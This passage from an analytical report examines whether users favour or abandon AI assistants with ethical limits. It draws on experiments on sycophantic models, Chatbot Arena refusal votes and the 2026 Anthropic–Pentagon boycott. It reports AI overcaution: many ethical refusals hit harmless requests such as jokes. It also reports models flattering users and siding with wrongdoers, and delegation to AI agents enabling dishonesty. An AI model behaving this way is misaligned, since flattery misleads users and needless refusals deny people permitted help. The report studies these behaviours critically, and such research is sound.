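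## Which AI behaviour users choose when they can compare

Studies of coffee, eggs and privacy are only indirect evidence about AI. In the past two years, researchers have had people talk to assistants that behave in different ways, and recorded which ones they rated highly, wanted to keep using or abandoned. This work bears on the third premise of the argument from approval to adoption, that ethical constraints on AI are like other ethical goods. Most of it is about flattery, which can harm the user more than anyone else, and much less is about constraints that protect other people to the user's disadvantage, like the one on Dana's honest assistant.

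### Flattery

*Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or endorse their actions when they don't deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in 11 models using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

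Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how people respond to flattery. In one, 804 people imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

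People who discussed their own conflict with the flattering version rated its replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. They were also more convinced they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, participants were 28% less willing to do so.

These results are all ratings and intentions, and each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between them. The alternative was also unusually harsh, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few companies would sell such an assistant. An advantage of 13% in intention to return is fairly small when the alternative is so unpleasant.

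A constraint on flattery mainly protects users from their own wishes. The findings on apologies suggest that it also protects other people, since a friend who never gets an apology loses something. But those findings may depend on the comparison with a harsh assistant. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. After a single conversation, the flattering assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both results can be right, because people can be unwilling to apologise without blaming the other person more.

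Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with three assistants, labelled only as Models A, B and C. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the one that supported their views, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

This is better evidence of demand than a rating, because each person had tried the alternatives. But people only stated a preference, after just three exchanges with each assistant, and the product was free. Also, 45.4% preferred an assistant that did not flatter them, which would be a large group of customers.

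It is unclear how many people realised that the assistant was flattering them. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests they wanted the pleasant conversation and did not mistake it for better guidance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, however, people called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as others described the critical one that way. A label might change the choices of users who can't tell that an AI is flattering them, but it will do little if they can tell and like it anyway.

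Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues shows something like the attitude–behaviour gap. They asked 228 people how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation about a personal problem, either with somebody close to them or with an AI. People wanted much less emotional support and recognition of their strengths from an AI than from a person. Yet the flattering assistant won the three-way choice largely because it made people feel understood. The comparison is loose because different people answered each question, and somebody can want sympathy mostly from friends but still enjoy it from a chatbot.

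Flattery kept its appeal over three weeks. In a longer experiment with 1,364 Americans, most had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, while a control group used no assistant. People with the flattering assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than users of the other two did, and felt increasingly understood. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral assistant (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three assistants, but this is weak evidence about whether customers would leave, because the researchers paid people to finish.

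More flattery does not always make an assistant more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" persona was instructed to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, the "baseline" had no special instructions, and the other two flattered the user mildly or strongly. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the baseline, 44.7% for the mildly flattering persona and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

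Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the personas about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. But neither flattering persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on any rating.

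A company could therefore lose approval by making its standard assistant stand up to users, and it might not gain any by making the assistant flatter them more. This fits the backlash against an update that made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. But the experiment had only about 50 people per persona, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from extra flattery.

Each rater had again met only one persona, and false agreement would mostly have harmed the users themselves. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the personas to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between personas. Honest criticism therefore brought no obvious benefit that might have made up for the lower ratings.

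The results don't show that people prefer false answers to true ones, because participants never chose between a pleasant falsehood and an unwelcome fact. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with a standard set of questions and measured user reactions in conversations about policy. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just its willingness to disagree. Truthfulness was the most common request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey, and a company might be able to provide it without losing approval if its assistant disagreed more warmly.

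### Agreement with the user's opinions

Some assistants could also win customers by agreeing with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in Britain spend three to five minutes discussing a controversial proposal, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership, with an assistant. They randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal.

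People trusted the assistant more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying. The effects were modest. People's opinions of the proposal correlated with their trust in the assistant at 0.29 when it argued for the proposal and −0.24 when it argued against, so opinion explained at most about 8% of the variation in trust. As in the flattery experiments with one assistant each, people rated the assistant rather than choosing between assistants.

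Participants also rated an assistant that shared their opinion as more persuasive, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. People who choose an assistant by how convincing it seems may therefore avoid the one they would learn the most from. This would mainly harm the users themselves, and perhaps public debate if many people make the same choice.

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a parent had to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. For a participant who put family first, one advisor recommended family time because being there is a way to care for the children. A second recommended the same, but because it would keep the parent free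 for a bigger job later. A third recommended the promotion because the money would help the family.

Participants said which advisor they would ask about a similar decision of their own. In 40% of their choices, they picked the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the advisor that matched both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative they had not considered, for reasons they accept.

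This is weak evidence that people like an AI to disagree with them. Two of the three advisors recommended the decision that matched the participant's values, and together they received 60% of the choices. The advisor that recommended the opposite got only about seven percentage points more than expected by chance. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, without asking what they would do. A devoted parent may already have been leaning towards the promotion, in which case the advisor that was meant to disagree with them actually agreed.

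The two experiments are easy to reconcile if people want an AI that is on their side but don't need it to approve every plan they make. Dana might like an assistant that told her honest messages would bring her more repeat customers. An assistant that put the buyer's interests ahead of hers would be much harder to accept. None of the advisors in the experiment did this. Even the one that disagreed appealed to values the participant already held.

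### Refusals

Refusals are a more direct test of whether users accept ethical limits. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Ethical refusals won only 8% of the time, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

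These votes are better evidence than answers about an imaginary chatbot, because users were judging responses to their own requests. But a vote rates only one answer and doesn't commit the user to using the model again. The votes also come only from the people who wanted the answers, not from anyone a refusal might protect.

Pasch compared ethical refusals with technical ones to find out whether users dislike the ethics or just the lack of an answer. In a technical refusal, the model says it is unable to help, for example because it has no internet access and can't look up the current price of gold. Technical refusals won 16% of the time overall and 13% against an ordinary answer. Users therefore seem to dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones, and Pasch suggests that ethical refusals can come across as moralising.

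However, the other model's answer may explain part of this difference. If one model can't look up the price of gold, the other probably can't either, so its answer may be an obvious guess. But if one model refuses to tell a joke and the other tells it, the refusal looks pointless. Users could therefore punish ethical refusals more severely than technical ones without objecting to ethics in particular.

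Many of the refusals seem to have been mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as hate, violence and illegal activity, flagged only 30% of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of the unflagged requests were for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games, where a refusal protects hardly anyone. Ethical refusals won 7% of comparisons when the tool had not flagged the request and 11% when it had. They won most often, 15% to 17% of the time, on requests involving illegal activity or hate speech. Users are thus more forgiving when the reason for a refusal is clear, but even refusals of flagged requests lost about four times as often as they won.

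A request that the tool does not flag can still harm somebody. If Dana asked for a polite message mentioning a rival offer that doesn't exist, the tool would probably not flag it, because the text contains no hate, violence or obvious crime. A refusal would then look needless, although it would save a buyer money. Pasch's comparison therefore cannot separate mistaken refusals from ones that protect people from ordinary dishonesty.

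The way an assistant refuses also matters. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated how ethically appropriate an assistant's responses were. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in these ratings, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Among the alternatives to a full answer, participants reacted worst to direct refusals and best to partial compliance, in which the assistant helps with some of the request. People's ethical judgements seem to depend heavily on whether they get any help.

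Pasch's data point the same way. In some answers, the model voiced an ethical concern but attempted the task anyway. These answers won 38% of all comparisons, and 27% of those against an ordinary answer, compared with 4% for an outright refusal. Models may attempt milder requests more often, which would explain some of that difference. But the difference is so large that users evidently mind a mention of ethics much less than going without an answer.

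Explanations also help when an assistant says it is unable to answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which explaining infrequent refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. People who received these explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received no refusals.

Better explanations and fewer mistakes could therefore reduce the penalty without weakening the constraint. But when a constraint protects other people, it often exists to withhold the help the user wants. Even if a company kindly explains why its assistant won't invent a rival offer, Dana still won't have her bluff. Partial compliance won't solve her problem either, unless an honest message would serve her nearly as well.

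An ethical refusal can greatly reduce an answer's chance of winning a comparison, but such refusals have little effect on a product overall because they are rare. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, after adjusting for the models involved and for features such as answer length. Only 2.7% of the answers in the study were ethical refusals, which implies a loss of only about one point in an average model's overall win rate. The loss would be much greater for someone whose work constantly triggers refusals.

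Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, reached a compatible conclusion using data from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. They modelled how users choose among AI models based on answer quality and the risk of refusal. Proprietary models refused more often than open-source ones but still had larger market shares because their answers were better. Their refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. An assistant that refuses more often may therefore lose some of a customer's requests but keep the customer. However, the market shares are estimated from votes on free answers, not from subscriptions.

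Records of what users did next avoid some of the problems with votes. AI models' answers vary randomly, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes fulfils a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared many conversations where this happened, across 15 mostly older models, to estimate how refusals affected a user's chance of sending another message. In one pair of conversations, two people asked the model Vicuna-13b for exactly the same speech in the style of a gangster. It refused one, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who kept chatting.

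Thirteen combinations of model and dataset gave reasonably precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have improved how the model refused, but the users and their requests may also have changed.

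A simple comparison would have exaggerated how much refusals hurt the company. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjusting for what they had asked reduced the difference to about 3 points. People who make risky requests apparently tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses.

Kireyev's results are the closest of these to revealed demand, because they record what people did in their own conversations. But leaving a conversation is not the same as cancelling a subscription, and a user who left may have returned the next day. Users who continued did not necessarily accept the refusal either. After refusals by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request. The study also covered only requests with at least some sign of risk, which would again leave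 out much everyday dishonesty. The results do not separate requests that could have harmed other people from those that put only the user at risk.

### Acting for the user against other people

Dana wants her assistant to deal with buyers on her behalf, so the person it might harm is the buyer. Researchers usually study this kind of delegation with simple games in which one player's gain can be another's loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such work, describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. But it also reports that delegation can lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. A 2025 paper by Nils Köbis and colleagues gives its worrying finding about AI in its title, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

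Both effects are plausible. Having to write down rules in advance may make people think harder about what is fair. Giving an agent a vague goal, such as getting the best price, may let them profit from its dishonesty without asking for it, which would be another case of chosen ignorance.

These experiments show how people use an agent but didn't test which agent they would choose. Somebody who wants to cheat will presumably prefer an agent that cooperates, but might still keep an honest one that was cheaper or better at everything else. Nguyen and Goto's survey of Vietnamese students has the same limitation. Many of the students clearly had a use for an assistant that helps with cheating, but nobody measured how many would switch if theirs stopped helping.

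Some people would rather not delegate at all. The review describes a game in which a group shares the risk of a collective loss. Most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play for themselves, possibly because some players had earned much more than others. Park and colleagues found similar reluctance when they asked people about using the study's three advisors for new tasks. People rejected all three in 12% of choices when the task was to give advice, but in 38% when the advisor would act on their behalf.

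Concern for third parties does not seem to explain that reluctance. People rejected every advisor in 37% of choices about personal matters, such as replying to an apology, and in 40% of choices about tasks that mainly affected others, such as screening job applicants. The tasks were hypothetical and none of the advisors had a selfish setting, so the choices are better evidence of people's desire for control than of their demand for ethical constraints.

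Two other experiments test the conflict between self-interest and fairness more directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to imagine that somebody had delegated a task to an AI, which could keep £10 or give any part of it to a stranger. They rated how socially appropriate each division would be, which is a measure of what this report calls stated approval.

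In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants made a choice with real money at stake. They could take 100 points and leave nothing for a charity that offsets carbon emissions, or take 60 points and give the charity 40. Some first received advice, from an AI or a person, to choose one of the options. The generous choice cost the participant money, while the harm from the selfish one fell on a third party. But the researchers assigned the advice, so the experiment does not show whether people would have picked a selfish or a generous advisor.

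The table shows how much weaker the evidence becomes when the constraint protects somebody else.

| AI behaviour | Most direct measure of what users want | Who bears the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering the user | Unpaid choice among three assistants (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Mostly the user, perhaps friends and family | 54.6% chose the flattering one |
| Sharing the user's opinion | Ratings after meeting one assistant (Eder and colleagues) | The user, and perhaps public debate | Higher ratings for agreement |
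| Fulfilling risky requests | Whether the user sent another message (Kireyev) | Varies: nobody, the user or other people | Refusals reduced this by 3 to 17 points in 7 of 13 cases |
| Acting selfishly for the user | Ratings of appropriateness, and choices after assigned advice | A stranger or a charity | No choice between a selfish and a fair agent |

On the whole, these experiments support the third premise for constraints that users notice. People tend to prefer an assistant that agrees with them and does what they ask, even though they say they want truthfulness and limits. But the preference for flattery is far from universal, and the refusal results mix harmless jokes with serious requests. A company couldn't use any of these figures to estimate how many customers it would lose by selling an assistant that won't lie for them.

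The charity experiment could test this with one change. Instead of assigning advice, researchers could let each participant hire one of two agents, one that always takes 100 points and one that takes 60 and gives the charity 40. If both agents were priced the same, a user who chose the fair one would give up 40 points, which is the $g$ in the condition for Dana's purchase. Repeating the choice with smaller sacrifices, say five or ten points, would show how many people accept a constraint when they give up little. A company could run a similar test by offering its customers both settings, provided that the setting affected real deals and the customers knew what each one did.

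## Whether users switch over a company's conduct

People can judge an assistant's flattery and refusals directly, but they rarely see which governments its maker sells to, or on what terms. In late February 2026, one such deal led to a public dispute. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, OpenAI announced its own agreement the next day, and some ChatGPT users organised a boycott.

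Economists use the term natural experiment for an event outside researchers' control that suddenly changes one thing and leaves most others the same. Here, people had learned something new about the companies, while ChatGPT and Claude answered questions much as they had the week before. The constraint belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table because the supplier gave up a sale without taking anything away from its users.

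### What each contract allowed

Anthropic was already selling Claude to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through the contract and safeguards in the models. The Pentagon wanted both limits removed so it could use Claude "for any lawful purpose". It threatened to drop the company, label it a "supply chain risk", and use emergency powers to force the change.

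Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and OpenAI announced its deal hours later.

The refusal was narrower than some of its admirers may have assumed. In his statement, Amodei supports using Claude for foreign intelligence and for planning military operations. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defence, but objects that today's AI is too unreliable to run them and that proper oversight doesn't exist yet.

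OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract wording is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars using the AI to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, after criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement.

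OpenAI argued that its deal was stricter than Anthropic's original contract. Its models would run only in the cloud, which it said ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and its own staff and safety software would monitor their use. But lawyers and former officials quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) said that words such as "intentional" gave the government a lot of leeway, and that only the full contract, which OpenAI had not released, could settle the matter. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about surveillance "misleading at best".

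### The first weekend

Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, published figures for the following days. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these changes in the United States, each compared with the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | – | +295% | – |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
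| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | – |
| ChatGPT daily users | – | −13% | −5% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. ChatGPT's downloads rose on Friday and then fell twice, ending about 6% below Thursday's level. That is a much smaller drop than it first appears from the table.

The 295% increase means that nearly four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, but we can't tell how many people that was without Friday's number. If 0.1% of users delete the app on an ordinary day, about 0.4% deleted it on Saturday. Lee also reports that uninstalls from Saturday to Tuesday averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. That is 12 days' worth of deletions in four days, eight more than usual, or an extra 0.8% of users in this example.

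Lee compares the 295% with a usual day-on-day figure of 9%, which is also easy to misread. The 9% is presumably an average of daily rises and falls, since uninstalls that grew by 9% every day would be 13 times higher after a month. Such averages run high. If uninstalls rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the average daily change is about +8%. Saturday's jump was still far outside the normal range.

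People who delete the app can keep using the website, keep paying, or reinstall the app a week later, so the number of daily users is a better guide to how many people left. That number fell by 17% over the weekend but was only 2% lower than the previous week, which suggests that most of the fall was normal for a weekend.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if just 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Even a 2% loss would hardly hurt ChatGPT, so the same weekend could appear as a large gain in Anthropic's figures and a small loss in OpenAI's.

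The website of QuitGPT, the group behind the boycott, claims a much larger number, 4 million participants, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). Even if all of them had been users and had left for good, that would be less than 0.4% of the 1.1 billion people who used ChatGPT each month by the end of May. Most of them cannot have been paying American customers, because OpenAI had only about 5 million of those in April. Joining a boycott also doesn't show that a person used the product before or stopped using it afterwards. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* describes online reaction, such as 30,000 upvotes for a Reddit post urging people to cancel, which is even weaker evidence of how many users left.

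In Change Research's poll, 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic against the Defense Secretary. Many of them had no ChatGPT account to delete, so we can't use that figure to calculate what share of Anthropic's supporters left ChatGPT. But if roughly half of ChatGPT's American users agreed with Anthropic, very few of those who agreed stopped using ChatGPT that week.

### Three months later

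At the start of 2026, ChatGPT had more than half of the market for AI assistants. By the end of May, its share was 46.4%, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at about 10.3%, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026). The boycott may not explain this decline, because ChatGPT was still growing but its rivals were growing faster. Pearl cites figures showing that ChatGPT's monthly users had increased by 62% in a year, while Claude's had increased by 640%. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives Gemini 662 million monthly users and Claude 245 million. Gemini gained share too, although Google had made no public stand against the Pentagon.

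Payments are a stricter test than monthly use, because many people try a free app once. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the firm Indagari analyzed card payments by about 28 million American consumers and found that the number paying for Claude rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. Sign-ups spiked in March, after the refusal, but growth continued afterward.

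That is a large increase, but Claude was already growing quickly. Winsome Marketing reports that Claude's paid subscribers more than tripled in the year to January, before the dispute. At that rate, they would have increased by about 50% between early January and mid-May. By this rough estimate, Claude had about a sixth more paying customers in May than if the earlier trend had continued.

Another set of card data shows much faster growth. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) found that 0.5% of American consumers were paying for an Anthropic product in April. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anthropic's share of buyers in these data had tripled since January. The two datasets cover different consumers, and Indagari's also includes payments by people who use Claude through their own software, so it isn't clear which growth rate is more accurate. At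 either rate, growth was faster than the old trend, and the Pentagon dispute is only one possible reason.

### Other reasons to try Claude

Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl in early February, mocking OpenAI's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before the campaign and stayed in the top ten afterwards. If so, the dispute moved Claude up only the last few places. But Lee's figures put Claude more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, two weeks after the game, so the dispute could account for more of the rise.

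Anthropic had also released its new Claude 4.6 models and several business products. It had recently added a feature that imports a user's saved information from other assistants, which made leaving ChatGPT easier. ChatGPT's new advertisements gave people a reason to leave that was unrelated to weapons.

A row with the president also brings free publicity, introducing a product to millions of people who may never have heard of it, whatever they think of the dispute. The Next Web suggests that another clash may have helped Claude with consumers in a similar way in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed security flaw. If so, customers were hardly rewarding the company for good conduct, since the complaint was that its models were unsafe. Indagari's data can't confirm the effect because they stop in mid-May.

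Timing helps to separate these causes. Uninstalls of ChatGPT quadrupled on the last day of February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, and one-star reviews of the app rose by 775% the same day. The dispute almost certainly caused the spike. An advertisement from early February doesn't explain the timing, and publicity for Claude doesn't explain the uninstalls or bad reviews well, because people can try a new app without deleting or criticizing the old one. It's much less clear how much the dispute contributed to Claude's growth in April and May, when new models and word of mouth also played a part.

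Claude's new customers may not have come from ChatGPT. The University of Maryland's Smith School describes a study of app-store data on seven assistants from 2023 to 2025. The study found that big product launches coincided with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading assistants took users from each other. A boycott should be different, since its purpose is to make people leave. But Gemini's downloads also grew by 9% a day on 27 and 28 February, compared with a usual 2%, so some of the interest may have been in AI assistants generally.

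### What subscribers usually switch for

Egan and colleagues provide the best evidence on ordinary switching. They used credit and debit card records covering 174 million American consumers and 114 billion transactions, from January 2021 to April 2026. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that their main analysis included only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, to be fairly sure that the records covered that person's main card. This left 82 million people. The records exclude free accounts and those that employers pay for.

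In April 2026, only 2.9% of these consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and nearly all of them were on plans costing $30 a month or less. Between 20% and 45% of subscribers were still paying after a year, depending on the provider. Faisal reports that OpenAI kept 77% of first-time subscribers after one month and about 45% after a year, while Anthropic kept about 65% and 30% over the same periods. Netflix and Spotify kept roughly 70% after a year.

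The true retention rates may be higher. The investment firm a16z reported in 2025 that 68% of ChatGPT's paying users stayed for 12 months. Card records may miss subscriptions bought through Apple or Google, so a customer who starts paying through the App Store could look like one who cancelled. Even at 68%, nearly a third of subscribers leave within a year for various reasons, so a boycott has to be large to be noticeable among the other cancellations.

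Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese summary of the paper, the share of users who switched to or renewed with OpenAI or Anthropic rose by about 25% in the month the company released a stronger model, and by 23% in the month after. Customers evidently notice differences between assistants and act on them, but the differences that show up in these records are mostly in what the assistant can do.

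Subscribers are also very sensitive to price. Egan and colleagues' model implies that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%, an elasticity of −4.6, which is larger in magnitude than for the supermarket coffees. By this rough measure, if OpenAI had lost 2% of its subscribers over the Pentagon deal, its sales would have fallen as much as they would from a 0.4% price rise, or about nine cents on a $20 plan. A 10% loss would have been equivalent to a rise of about 43 cents.

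Egan and colleagues found that people's preferences for particular AI providers are weak compared with their taste for AI in general. People who value OpenAI's products tend to value Anthropic's too, with a correlation of 0.89 according to 凤凰网's summary. Customers who would pay only a company whose ethics they approved of should show a strong preference for one provider, so a large group of them is unlikely, at least before the dispute. The data include only two months after the dispute, and anyone in the one-year retention figures must have subscribed by April 2025.

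How long the people who joined Claude in March 2026 stay should therefore help show why they joined. If they joined on principle, a larger share than usual should still be paying in March 2027. If most joined out of brief curiosity or anger, they should leave at least as quickly as Anthropic's other customers, about half of whom leave within three months. The Next Web reported in June that ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new sign-ups, though the gap was closing.

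### A protest that cost almost nothing

In March 2026, conditions were very favorable for switching chatbots over ethics. The difference between the companies was widely covered in the news, Claude and ChatGPT both had free versions, and the leading models had become similar in quality, according to Egan and colleagues. Some users posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude. People could also keep both, as many advanced users do, according to a specialist quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026).

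The episode most resembles the Fair Trade label on coffee that cost no more than before. It shows that a company's conduct can lead some customers to switch when they give up almost nothing by switching. Nobody had to accept a worse assistant, and no former ChatGPT user lost anything because the Pentagon couldn't use Claude for surveillance. So the episode provides hardly any evidence about whether Dana would give up $7 a month for an assistant that won't bluff. If anything, the small fall in ChatGPT's use when switching was this easy is discouraging for constraints that require users to give something up.

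The evidence is more encouraging for a company that wants to limit its own conduct, because a small fraction of a giant competitor's customers can be a lot of new business. But the new subscriptions may not have made up for the lost contract, which was worth up to $200 million and went to OpenAI, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If the 0.5% of American consumers who paid Anthropic in April is about 1 million people, and that number had tripled since January, Anthropic added nearly 700,000 paying customers. At $20 a month, they would pay about $165 million in a year if they all stayed, and most new subscribers don't. Many of them would also have subscribed without the dispute. Customers abroad would add to the total, and lost business with other federal agencies would reduce it, so it is unclear whether the refusal paid for itself.

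Grok, xAI's assistant, may be evidence against the idea that customers reliably punish bad conduct. It faced a scandal in 2026 over abusive images that people made with it, yet xAI kept about 33% of its subscribers for a year, slightly more than Anthropic did. This is weak evidence, since most of that year came before 2026 and a yearly average could hide a wave of cancellations in one month. Grok doesn't show that looser limits attract customers either. xAI gives users more control than its rivals do, but Pearl reports that Sensor Tower grouped Grok with Perplexity, Meta AI and DeepSeek in an "other" category with 5% of the market between them.

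### Can customers tell which company is more ethical?

A customer who wanted to reward the more ethical company in March 2026 had to compare two military contracts without being able to read either in full. OpenAI claimed the same red lines as Anthropic, plus one more. Few people knew enough about surveillance law, weapons policy and software to judge whether OpenAI's cloud-only system protected Americans better than Anthropic's contract terms. It was much easier to see that Anthropic had said no to the Pentagon and OpenAI had said yes.

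Some people were probably judging the companies' politics. Axios reports that people calling for a boycott also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. QuitGPT's website describes the contract as "Trump's killer robot deal". In Change Research's poll, Democrats and Republicans differed widely on the dispute. People who boycott on those grounds are still responding to a company's conduct, but their boycott is weak evidence of demand for ethical limits on AI, because they might ignore a similar contract under a president they liked.

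Pearl writes that the dispute made Anthropic "a sort of folk hero" and that this reputation was probably somewhat unearned, because the company had never objected to military use as such. Criticism of its wider record became much louder in November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning others about the danger. The organisers also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally in February, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms. People who switched to Claude that weekend were rewarding the refusal, which they had heard about, and few are likely to have weighed it against the dropped commitments.

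The two decisions concern different dangers, so a person can admire the refusal and still agree with the statement. Surveillance and autonomous weapons are ways a government might use a model, whereas a commitment to pause is meant to protect people from models that nobody can control. A single reputation for being "ethical" covers both, and a company can earn it with the decision that is easier to understand. A customer who believed the whole statement would know that Anthropic fell short, but would still have to work out whether OpenAI, Google or xAI was any safer.

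## How to forecast demand from survey answers

Nobody sells two assistants that differ only in whether they will bluff for their user, so a company that wants to know how many people like Dana would choose the honest one has to ask them. This problem is common with new products. Schmidt, Steiner and colleagues point out in *Hitting the bullseye* that researchers can only ask hypothetically what people would pay for something that doesn't exist yet. For decades, economists have compared hypothetical answers with real payments, and the results give a rough idea of how much to discount survey answers.

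### Ways of asking

The simplest tool is an intention scale, from "definitely would not buy" to "definitely would buy". To turn the answers into a forecast, someone has to estimate what fraction of the people who give each answer will buy. For example, if 20% of people say "definitely" and 30% say "probably", and three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second buy but nobody else does, then 22.5% of those asked will buy. A coffee company can take these fractions from its earlier launches, but nobody has sales records for assistants designed not to bluff. People also have to guess how they would use a product they have never owned. The robotaxi study by Wei and colleagues suggests they can guess badly, since the factors that predicted intentions differed from those that predicted actual use.

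Researchers can also ask directly about money, either with an open question ("What is the most you would pay?") or a closed one ("Would you pay $22?"). Many pricing specialists prefer less direct choice experiments like Zou's because they resemble shopping. In *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) quote a textbook's claim that direct questioning "should never be accepted as a valid methodology".

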